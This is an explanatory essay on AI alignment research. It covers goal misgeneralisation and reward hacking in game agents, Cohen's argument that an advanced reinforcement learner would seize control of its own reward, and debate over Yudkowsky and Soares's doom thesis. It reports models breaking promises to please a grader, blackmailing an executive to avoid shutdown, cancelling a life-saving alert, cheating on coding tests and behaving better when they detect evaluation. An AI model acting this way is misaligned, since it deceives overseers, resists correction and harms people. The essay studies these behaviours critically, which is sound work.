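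In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later renamed *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end. It sometimes bumped into the coin on the way but generally ignored it.

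Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The researchers think the small difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

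Koch and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. They trained one agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. Another agent had to open chests with keys and received a reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it helped to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it had no use for, before opening the last chest.

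Koch and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Randomizing even 2%, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end in tests, and randomizing more levels reduced it further.

### Why a correct reward did not help

The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted, 1 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. Training adjusts the agent only according to the rewards it receives. Because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, these rewards were the same whether the agent was learning to get the coin or to go right. Which of the two it learned depended on the algorithm's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to move right because that is such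 a simple rule for choosing actions.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. A system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one intended in training. The term does not cover an agent that loses its competence there. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, turned one agent's view of its world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They classify this as a failure of capability.

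The easiest way to tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation is to check whether the agent still earns a high reward when it misbehaves. The boat earned a very high score as it circled the lagoon, while the CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin had moved. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already drawn a related distinction between specification problems, where the reward differs from what the designers want, and robustness problems, where the reward is right but the agent still fails. A better reward function would have fixed the boat's behaviour, whereas CoinRun's reward function was already correct and the agent needed more varied training.

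This distinction is not sharp, because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. On that view, the CoinRun designers specified their task badly by always putting the coin in the same place. Under either description, designers have to anticipate which features of training might mislead the agent, as well as write down what they want.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its training contains the evidence needed to tell that goal from the right one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples for reward while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but never earned a reward. Each training game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so shields were useful. In longer test games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept gathering shields and collected fewer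 apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made of such failures

*Concrete Problems*, whose six authors included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, appeared in June 2016, six months before OpenAI published the boat's behaviour. It already cited agents that exploited glitches to win video games. It also cited an electronic circuit that a genetic algorithm had evolved to keep time, but which instead acted as a radio and picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

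"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses accidents without invoking superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that focusing on extreme scenarios could make discussions needlessly speculative and imprecise, and they proposed five problems that researchers could study on existing systems. For a cleaning robot, the problems are how to keep it from knocking over a vase that its reward doesn't mention, how to stop it from gaming the reward, how to supervise it when checking its work properly takes hours, how to let it try things out without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and how to make it behave sensibly in a factory if it learned to clean in an office. CoastRunners is an example of the second problem, and CoinRun is close to the fifth.

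Amodei and colleagues also traced reward hacking to general causes, not just individual designers' mistakes. One is that an agent usually sees only part of the world, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is that complicated systems have more bugs to exploit. They suggested several defences and described the weaknesses of each. A cap on the reward stops an agent from chasing enormous scores, but the robot can still close its eyes. Designers could plant a loophole as a trip wire and stop any agent that uses it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

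The paper gave people worried about AI a research programme that did not depend on any view of superintelligence. But its categories follow the stages of technical design, and real accidents don't always fit them neatly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real-world cases to look for difficulties that such frameworks overlook.

### Harmless bugs?

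A sceptic can accept all these results and remain unworried. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game. Rewarding progress around the course would probably have stopped the circling, and moving a few coins largely fixed CoinRun. The agents were narrow systems that contained no information about anything outside their games, and they did not hide what they were doing. A list of 60 failures also does not show how often training goes wrong, because nobody counted the agents that behaved as intended. Amodei and colleagues conceded that in simple systems developers may be able to correct such problems "without too much harm". For example, an advertising system with a broken reward might lose some revenue until its owners replaced it.

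The reply is that these fixes all depended on somebody noticing the problem. Anyone who looked only at the boat's score would have thought it was racing well. The CoinRun agent's problem was harder to notice, because in training both its score and its behaviour were what the designers wanted. Koch and colleagues exposed it by moving the coin, an easy test to think of because the original game always puts the coin at the end of the level. The developers of a large system do not have a list of the coincidences in its training data to test in this way. Amodei and colleagues warned that reward hacking inside a larger system "can often go undetected".

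Shah and colleagues found one example of this failure in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. Those researchers had trained it to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one penalty after another, even though it could see the penalties. It still navigated around obstacles as skilfully as before, but it would usually have done better by standing still.

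A mistake may also become apparent too late to correct. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As it became good at chopping, it usually felled them all, and it learned to leave some only after a long period with almost no reward. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not return once the last one was gone, the agent felled them all and had no chance to learn from the mistake.

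The sceptic seems right about the game agents, which did no damage and were easy to repair. But their record is poor evidence that developers will catch similar errors in systems whose work people can't easily check, or whose mistakes they can't undo. Armstrong and colleagues' attempted solution to CoinRun shows how much a repair can require. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, let the agent explore 50 of the altered levels without reward and produce two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person then chose between the guesses, and the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels. This was a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in over a quarter of the levels, and the method needed access to the altered levels before the test.

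### What carried over to larger systems

Both kinds of failure can occur outside video games. Language models have since learned to cheat on training tasks whose checks were faulty, and a system with enough access could tamper with the reward itself. Shah and colleagues also found a mild case of goal misgeneralisation in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown values that it had to get from the user. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer. They had instructed it to answer once all the values were known, but in every example a question came before the answer.

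Pretraining on human text gives current language models much of the common sense that the game agents lacked. The boat agent had no concept of a race, but a language model can draw on the fact that people enter races to finish them, and it can follow an instruction to do so. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that an agent trained to imitate people would have completed the course, since the vast majority of people would try to. The underlying problem remains, because after pretraining developers apply reinforcement learning with rewards that are still proxies for what they want.

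These experiments also provide no direct evidence about power-seeking. They support the premise that alignment is difficult, but the agents had no opportunity to take control of anything outside their games. It is also unclear whether the CoinRun agent had a goal in the sense the paperclip argument requires. Koch and colleagues say that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behaviour, without assuming that the goal is represented anywhere inside it.

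The researchers examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. To test whether the actor was heading for the place where the critic's estimates were highest, the researchers made the wall permeable. If it was, the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept moving right. Training had given the two parts different substitutes for the coin, so "get to the end of the level" described the agent well only when the level had a solid end, whereas a paperclip maximiser would pursue the same goal in any setting.

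## An agent that takes control of its own reward

The boat circled its lagoon because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, and the CoinRun agent ignored the coin because its training levels were too alike. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning (RL) agent would be dangerous even if its designers avoided both mistakes. Their paper, published shortly before ChatGPT's release, is the most explicit argument of its time that advanced RL is dangerous in itself, because they state what has to be true for the danger to arise.

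### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the central example in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The example includes the box to remove the usual worry about badly chosen rewards. The designers want an AI agent to raise the number, so they point a camera at the box. A program reads the digits in the image and sends the result to the agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward it receives.

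After a while the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit those rewards perfectly, because the camera has always recorded the number the box displayed.

The agent can test what happens when the two numbers differ. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent slides a sheet of paper reading 0.9 in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 0.9, so the distal model is wrong. No experiment could refute the proximal model in the same way, because the agent learns about the box only through the signal that reaches it. Cohen and his co-authors say the agent can never separate the message from what it refers to.

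The test is more likely to be worth running the longer the agent expects to keep collecting rewards. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 0.6 per step, and permanently holding a 1 in front of the camera would bring 1 per step if the proximal model is right. The agent gives up one step's reward to run the test. If it has 1,000 steps left and thinks the two models are equally likely, it can expect to gain about 1/2 × 0.4 × 999, or roughly 200. In a contrasting case of Cohen's, the test isn't worth running because the agent thinks one model is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

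### Why it would not stop at a sheet of paper

People would switch the agent off if they noticed the paper, or if it rewrote the part of its computer's memory that stores the reward. Cohen therefore thinks small-scale tampering is a poor plan for an agent that cares about the distant future. Its best plan is to make sure that nobody can ever interfere. For the same reason, he doubts that moderately advanced agents would show a milder form of the problem. If he is right, good behaviour from weaker systems is weak evidence that more advanced ones will behave well.

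An agent in full control of its reward could still use more resources. In a summary that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Marcus Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the threats to the camera, and point out that spending more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. In the interview, Cohen imagines the agent raising its chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. The agent's objective includes no penalty for using energy, so it would pursue a gain that a person would think a waste of effort. People would have to compete with it for all the usable energy on Earth, and Cohen and Hutter expect them to lose. This is another case of instrumental convergence, in which the final goal comes from the reward signal.

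Other AI systems would not help as guards if they were agents of the same kind. Cohen imagines the strongest agent offering the guards maximum reward forever to stay out of the way, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. Two equally powerful agents could likewise share a defence against comets, since it would protect both their rewards. But this argument doesn't rule out guards of a different kind, such as systems that maximise only their next few rewards.

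### Six assumptions

Cohen gives six assumptions, which are roughly as follows:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments that distinguish the two models are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it enough power to secure its reward.
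6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 5 and 6 play much the same role as the capability premise in the general argument. Of the assumptions specific to this argument, Assumption 3 matters most. Cohen thinks it is false for an agent that only plays chess. Such an agent can explain its rewards very simply, by supposing that they come from winning. The alternative explanation, which involves planet Earth and a computer that somebody could tamper with, is so much more complicated that the agent would never test it. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

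The interviewers suggested that designers could teach the agent the difference by sometimes covering the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that the resulting reward was false. Cohen replied that the agent could keep the proximal model with a small amendment, namely that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. He conceded that enough such tricks might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to investigate this.

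How far ahead the agent plans also matters a great deal, though it enters the argument only through assumption 4. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards sacrifices much of what it cares about when it experiments, and it has no time to take over the world. Even so, an agent that maximised reward over the next hour might try to break the clock that ends the hour. Cohen proposes sealing the agent in a room with its human operator and ending the exercise before the operator leaves, which is meant to make assumption 5 false. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts, so radically new plans look bad to it. The 2022 paper discusses several such ways to avoid the danger, including training a system to imitate people, and raises concerns about all of them.

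### Does training with reward produce a desire for reward?

The argument also assumes that the agent chooses its actions to get reward. Alex Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorem, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete the task without reward, and he argues that reinforcement learning need not produce one.

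Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which mostly concerned trash, such as a tendency to grab it when it comes into view. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but it still has no motive to press the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about doing so.

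Turner argues that agents won't necessarily aim for reward just because training selects for those that get a lot of it, since training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward. If the robot always works in a blue room, nobody expects it to tidy for the sake of blue walls. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people do not make that their aim.

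Turner also uses instrumental convergence against the idea. A robot that cares about tidying would foresee that pressing the button might make it care about button presses instead, and that the trash would then not get put away. So it would leave the button alone, just as Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched to draughts. But a footnote quotes Turner's colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks the robot would probably still want control of the button for another reason, to stop people from changing its values.

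Cohen replied to this argument in the interview. He described an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. It can't know in advance what each game requires, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with whatever it observes. He also asked whether an agent could get far more reward than any person "without trying". As for evolution, it is slow and can only test what really happens. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, but a training program with a good model of the world could present an agent with similar imagined situations and correct its behaviour before it meets them.

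The video game example proves less than Cohen suggests. An agent might use the score to learn what a game is about and then care about the game, just as a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever without wanting to cool the thermometer. Cohen's point about performance is stronger. When developers train one system on many different tasks, learning to work out what earns reward helps with all of them. Turner himself accepted that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward.

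### Two kinds of agent

Cohen and Turner are largely describing different machines. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay concerns "model-free policy gradient" methods. In the simplest of these, called REINFORCE, the agent takes an action a in state s and receives a reward R, and the training program then changes the network's internal numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that would raise this probability fastest, and α sets the step size. A large reward makes the action more likely next time. The training program uses the reward only as a multiplier, so the network may never receive it as an input or predict it.

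Cohen's agent has a model that predicts future rewards, and it picks the action a with the highest value of

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ | a]

where r₁ is the next reward and m is the number of future steps the agent cares about. Reward is part of every decision this agent makes, so its beliefs about where reward comes from directly affect what it does. Turner accepts that an agent explicitly built this way would be deadly. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that weighs up every computable explanation of its experience and maximises expected reward. He just doesn't think training pushes real systems towards AIXI. Cohen expects good enough training to produce something similar inside a network, whether or not anybody designs it.

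Current language models don't fit either description well. Developers commonly train them with policy gradient methods, and a model usually receives no reward once it is in use. But pretraining has taught it what rewards and graders are. Training couldn't reinforce thoughts about reward in Turner's robot because it had none, but a language model may have them from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse what pretraining changes.

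### Testing whether models follow the grader

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. These came from a reinforcement learning run to improve capabilities, without safety training. The researchers tested whether the models were trying to do what people intended or to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. Both motives lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what people intended, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

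They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A model that only read such claims in a prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

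The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so only learning about a grader that rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

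Højmark and colleagues also used neutral preferences, such as whether computer code should have single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please a known authority, and the test correctly identified that authority on short programming tasks.

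These results count against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive, at least for language models after heavy reinforcement learning without safety training. They don't establish that the models valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish this from pleasing the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Choosing the grader's side in a coding task is also very different from seizing the grading process and defending it, as in Cohen's scenario.

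Højmark and colleagues warn of a more immediate problem for developers. More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun, but it may not work on a model that seeks reward. If such a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each new case, it gets full reward every time, and training has nothing to correct. The extra button failed to rule out Cohen's proximal model for much the same reason.

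### A ban on building long-term planners

Cohen and four co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned the argument into a policy proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). They observe that an advanced system given the objective of maximising its reward has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it if they may at some point withhold that reward. They extend this to all long-term planning agents, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. Such agents would also have reasons to deceive people and resist control.

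They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The article's abstract also mentions mandatory reporting. Extending the argument to all long-term planners makes it less vulnerable to Turner's objection, because it no longer requires the agent to want reward. But it then depends on the disputed strong form of instrumental convergence.

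Later papers propose other limits. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's team proposes building a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. Meanwhile, companies have kept building agents for longer tasks, so a rule against sufficiently capable long-term planners would now need explicit thresholds for capability and planning horizon.

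The *Science* article argues for a ban rather than a testing requirement, on the grounds that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers might have to give a system a real chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. Testers can partly avoid this problem by changing a model's beliefs about its grader, which shows how the model's behaviour depends on those beliefs without giving it anything real to seize. Nobody knows whether this method would still work on a system that plans far better than people do, because it might realise that testers had planted the beliefs.

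## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the charge that its case cannot be tested

If nobody can safely test a system that plans far better than people do, forecasts about it have to rely on theory and on evidence from weaker systems. Critics of the best-known recent forecast, made in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), complain that it is nearly all theory. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Soares is its president, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They mean the title literally. Their thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

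### How the book argues

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers do not write a model's goals into it. Developers use gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score, and nobody can read a list of aims from the billions of numbers that result. Training for success at hard tasks also favours systems that keep working towards an outcome and find ways round obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as wanting something, whether or not the system feels anything.

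They then argue, by comparing training to evolution, that a system's preferences will not match what its developers trained it for. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, including a taste for sugar and fat, which were scarce, but it did not make people want as many descendants as possible. Once people had the technology, they made ice cream, and later sweeteners that provide almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for could hardly have predicted this, let alone that people would like ice cream frozen but not melted. They say a model will likewise acquire preferences for things that merely accompanied good scores in training, and will pursue them in unexpected ways once it has more options.

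In one example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company called Galvanic that trains an AI, Mink, to delight its users and keep them talking. Even a small complication in how training shapes Mink's preferences could leave it wanting something other than happy customers, such as artificial conversation partners that are easier to delight than people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". They argue that few strange preferences are best satisfied by a world with people in it, so a superintelligence that could take control would do so, and everybody would die as a side effect. This last step is instrumental convergence again, and one of the book's three parts presents it as a story about an AI named Sable.

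Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence because of a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, while after it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Developers can run as many experiments as they like on the weak system, but none will include the most important condition, an AI that could win. Their ideas still have to work on the strong system the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot reach for repairs if something breaks on the way.

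### The charge

The fullest reply came two months later from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are hardly neutral, since they founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work, but their criticisms should be judged on their merits. They complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The chapter with the main argument for misalignment has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, but almost no research on real models.

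Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes predictions about existing systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they call a theory of how training works functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, because nobody could check it in time.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away the evidence that does exist. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never appeared in training, and Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness is poor evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could be doubted in the same way. A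 coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

The coworker is a poor comparison because nobody trained him to bring cookies by adjusting his brain thousands of times, and because we know a lot about human motives from being human. A job applicant who has rehearsed her answers for months is a closer match. Good answers still count in her favour, but less than they would if she had not prepared.

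Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares can discount good behaviour only so far. An observation can support a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it, at least slightly. Suppose someone puts the probability that a model has dangerous hidden aims at 50%. She expects a certain test to reveal bad behaviour 30% of the time if the model has such aims and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A bad result would raise her probability to 75%, and a clean one would lower it to about 44%. Ten clean results would lower it to about 7% if the tests were independent, but the effect is smaller if the same training produced the good behaviour in all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single friendly conversation shows very little. But if they cite misbehaving models as support, they also have to accept the very large number of uneventful conversations as some evidence against their view.

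### Is training like evolution?

Barnett and colleagues think the comparison with evolution fails because natural selection works only on the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. The genome contains nothing a person learns during life, so evolution can influence motives only crudely. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think it is more like learning within a lifetime, whose results are often predictable. For example, a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

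A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that developers can adjust all those connections only through a simple scoring formula and a standard updating rule, both short enough to fit into DNA. The commenter added that, in practice, people try out scoring formulas to see what works, which does not give them fine control.

Both descriptions of gradient descent are correct. It can change every number in a network, but its only measure of what the developers want is the score on the training examples. It therefore controls behaviour on those examples closely, but does not correct a difference that never shows up in them. Training adjusted every part of the CoinRun agent directly, and the agent still ran past the coin. So Barnett and colleagues are wrong to suggest that direct adjustment ensures you get what you train for. CoinRun offers only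 limited support for Yudkowsky and Soares, though, because slightly more varied training removed most of the problem.

The example of lending at interest also assumes that the learner has human dispositions, which is in dispute. Children absorb the morality around them partly because they are born with those dispositions, and the learner in the book may not have them. On the other hand, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and no evolved creature has done that before developing its motives.

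*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes a comparison that seems better than either. A breeder, unlike nature, knows what he wants and can inspect each generation before choosing the next. People who bred dogs for tameness mostly got tame dogs, along with some inherited diseases, which suggests that deliberate selection gives fairly good control with unwanted side effects. But no dog has ever been able to overpower all the breeders, so the comparison cannot settle what would happen with an AI that could overpower its developers.

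If evolution were a good guide to machine learning, it should also predict other facts about machine learning. Two people argue over this in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*. One suggests that both processes can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best unless the step size increases. The other takes this to imply that training should work better when the step size rises and falls than when it steadily shrinks, and replies that this is false as far as they know. Evolution does show that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. But it is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often this happens, and "vanishingly unlikely" is much too strong a conclusion to draw.

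### Alien motives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from real models, in an online supplement to the book. They list six kinds of behaviour that they think an "alien drives" theory predicts:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic made up.
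- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, since Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept morally similar superintelligent AIs.

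They are right that the behaviour is familiar. Blackmail, cheating, flattery and bigotry are old human vices, all described in the text these models are trained on, so the list gives little support to the idea that the systems have alien motives. But human-like motives are not necessarily safe. One commenter on the forum called the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a single person who became superintelligent would also bring a high risk of disaster. Another correctly objected that this is no longer the book's argument. The difference matters because Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction only on the expectation that an AI's aims will be so strange that almost nothing satisfying them would include living people. An AI with human-like aims would be more like a ruler whom nobody can remove. History gives plenty of reasons to fear such rulers, though few have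 wanted to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that models behave very oddly when people give them strange inputs designed to get around their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues think this is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, since they see no reason to expect people to choose inputs to make it misbehave. This is doubtful, because people already try to make every publicly available model misbehave.

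Joe Carlsmith suggests in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien drives could still be safe if it reliably turned down chances to gain power over people. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this would work, but he thinks relying on it would be extremely dangerous. If developers have to try it with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to another arrangement.

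### The blackmail study

The blackmail is the most disputed item on the list. Anthropic tested for it in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), using 16 leading models from several companies. In the main scenario, a model controlled an email account at a fictional firm and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the emails it learned that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day, that the firm's new strategy conflicted with its goal, and that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair.

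Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In control runs, where the model faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict with its goal, the models consistently behaved well. Direct instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would have brought help.

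The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being evaluated. This suggests that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is a problem for anyone who relies on testing. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

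A month later, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised this whole kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The paper compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that conflict with its developers', to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The best-known pupil was a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. His teachers believed he was forming sentences, until Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, studied the recordings and found that Nim was largely copying signs people had just made to him. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are repeating the mistakes of that period by attributing human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacking a strong theory of what they are looking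 for.

The complaint about anecdotes does not fit *Agentic Misalignment* well, because the paper reports rates over many runs and includes control conditions. The comparison with Nim is a stronger objection. Anthropic's researchers put the threat, the secret and the deadline into one short set of emails and deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on many thrillers could simply be continuing a familiar plot. The researchers acknowledged that placing so much important information together may have made blackmail unusually salient. The 96% rate in this setting therefore does not show how often a model would blackmail someone at an ordinary company.

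The result still matters, because a threat sent by an agent with access to a real mailbox would do the same harm whether the agent wanted to survive or was continuing a familiar story. There is separate evidence on whether models act out characters they have learned from text. For the book, the study supports the modest claim that training models to be helpful had not, by mid-2025, removed harmful behaviour in situations their developers had not prepared them for. It does not support the claim that their motives are alien, and Barnett and colleagues can fairly point out that Kyle's predicament could have come from a human novel.

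Anthropic also said in June 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. That statement now needs qualifying because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026, though they did so during a test and did not blackmail anyone.

### What the theory predicted

Barnett and colleagues claim that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, and that when the evidence came in, they said it had always been compatible with their views. The record is more mixed than that, but this is the most serious part of the charge, because a theory that can explain any result only after the fact deserves little trust.

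Models now show misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, that some people credit MIRI with predicting. MIRI was right to take the problem seriously, but that required no special foresight, because researchers had seen it before MIRI existed, as another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay showed. A 1998 paper on learning to ride a simulated bicycle describes an agent that rode in circles because it earned reward for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away from it. In a 2004 paper, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track learned to drive forwards along a straight stretch and then reverse over it.

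Resistance to shutdown is a better example of a successful prediction, since Omohundro predicted it long before anyone could test a capable system. But he expected that having a goal would produce resistance that was hard to remove, whereas clearer instructions removed most of the resistance that researchers found in 2025.

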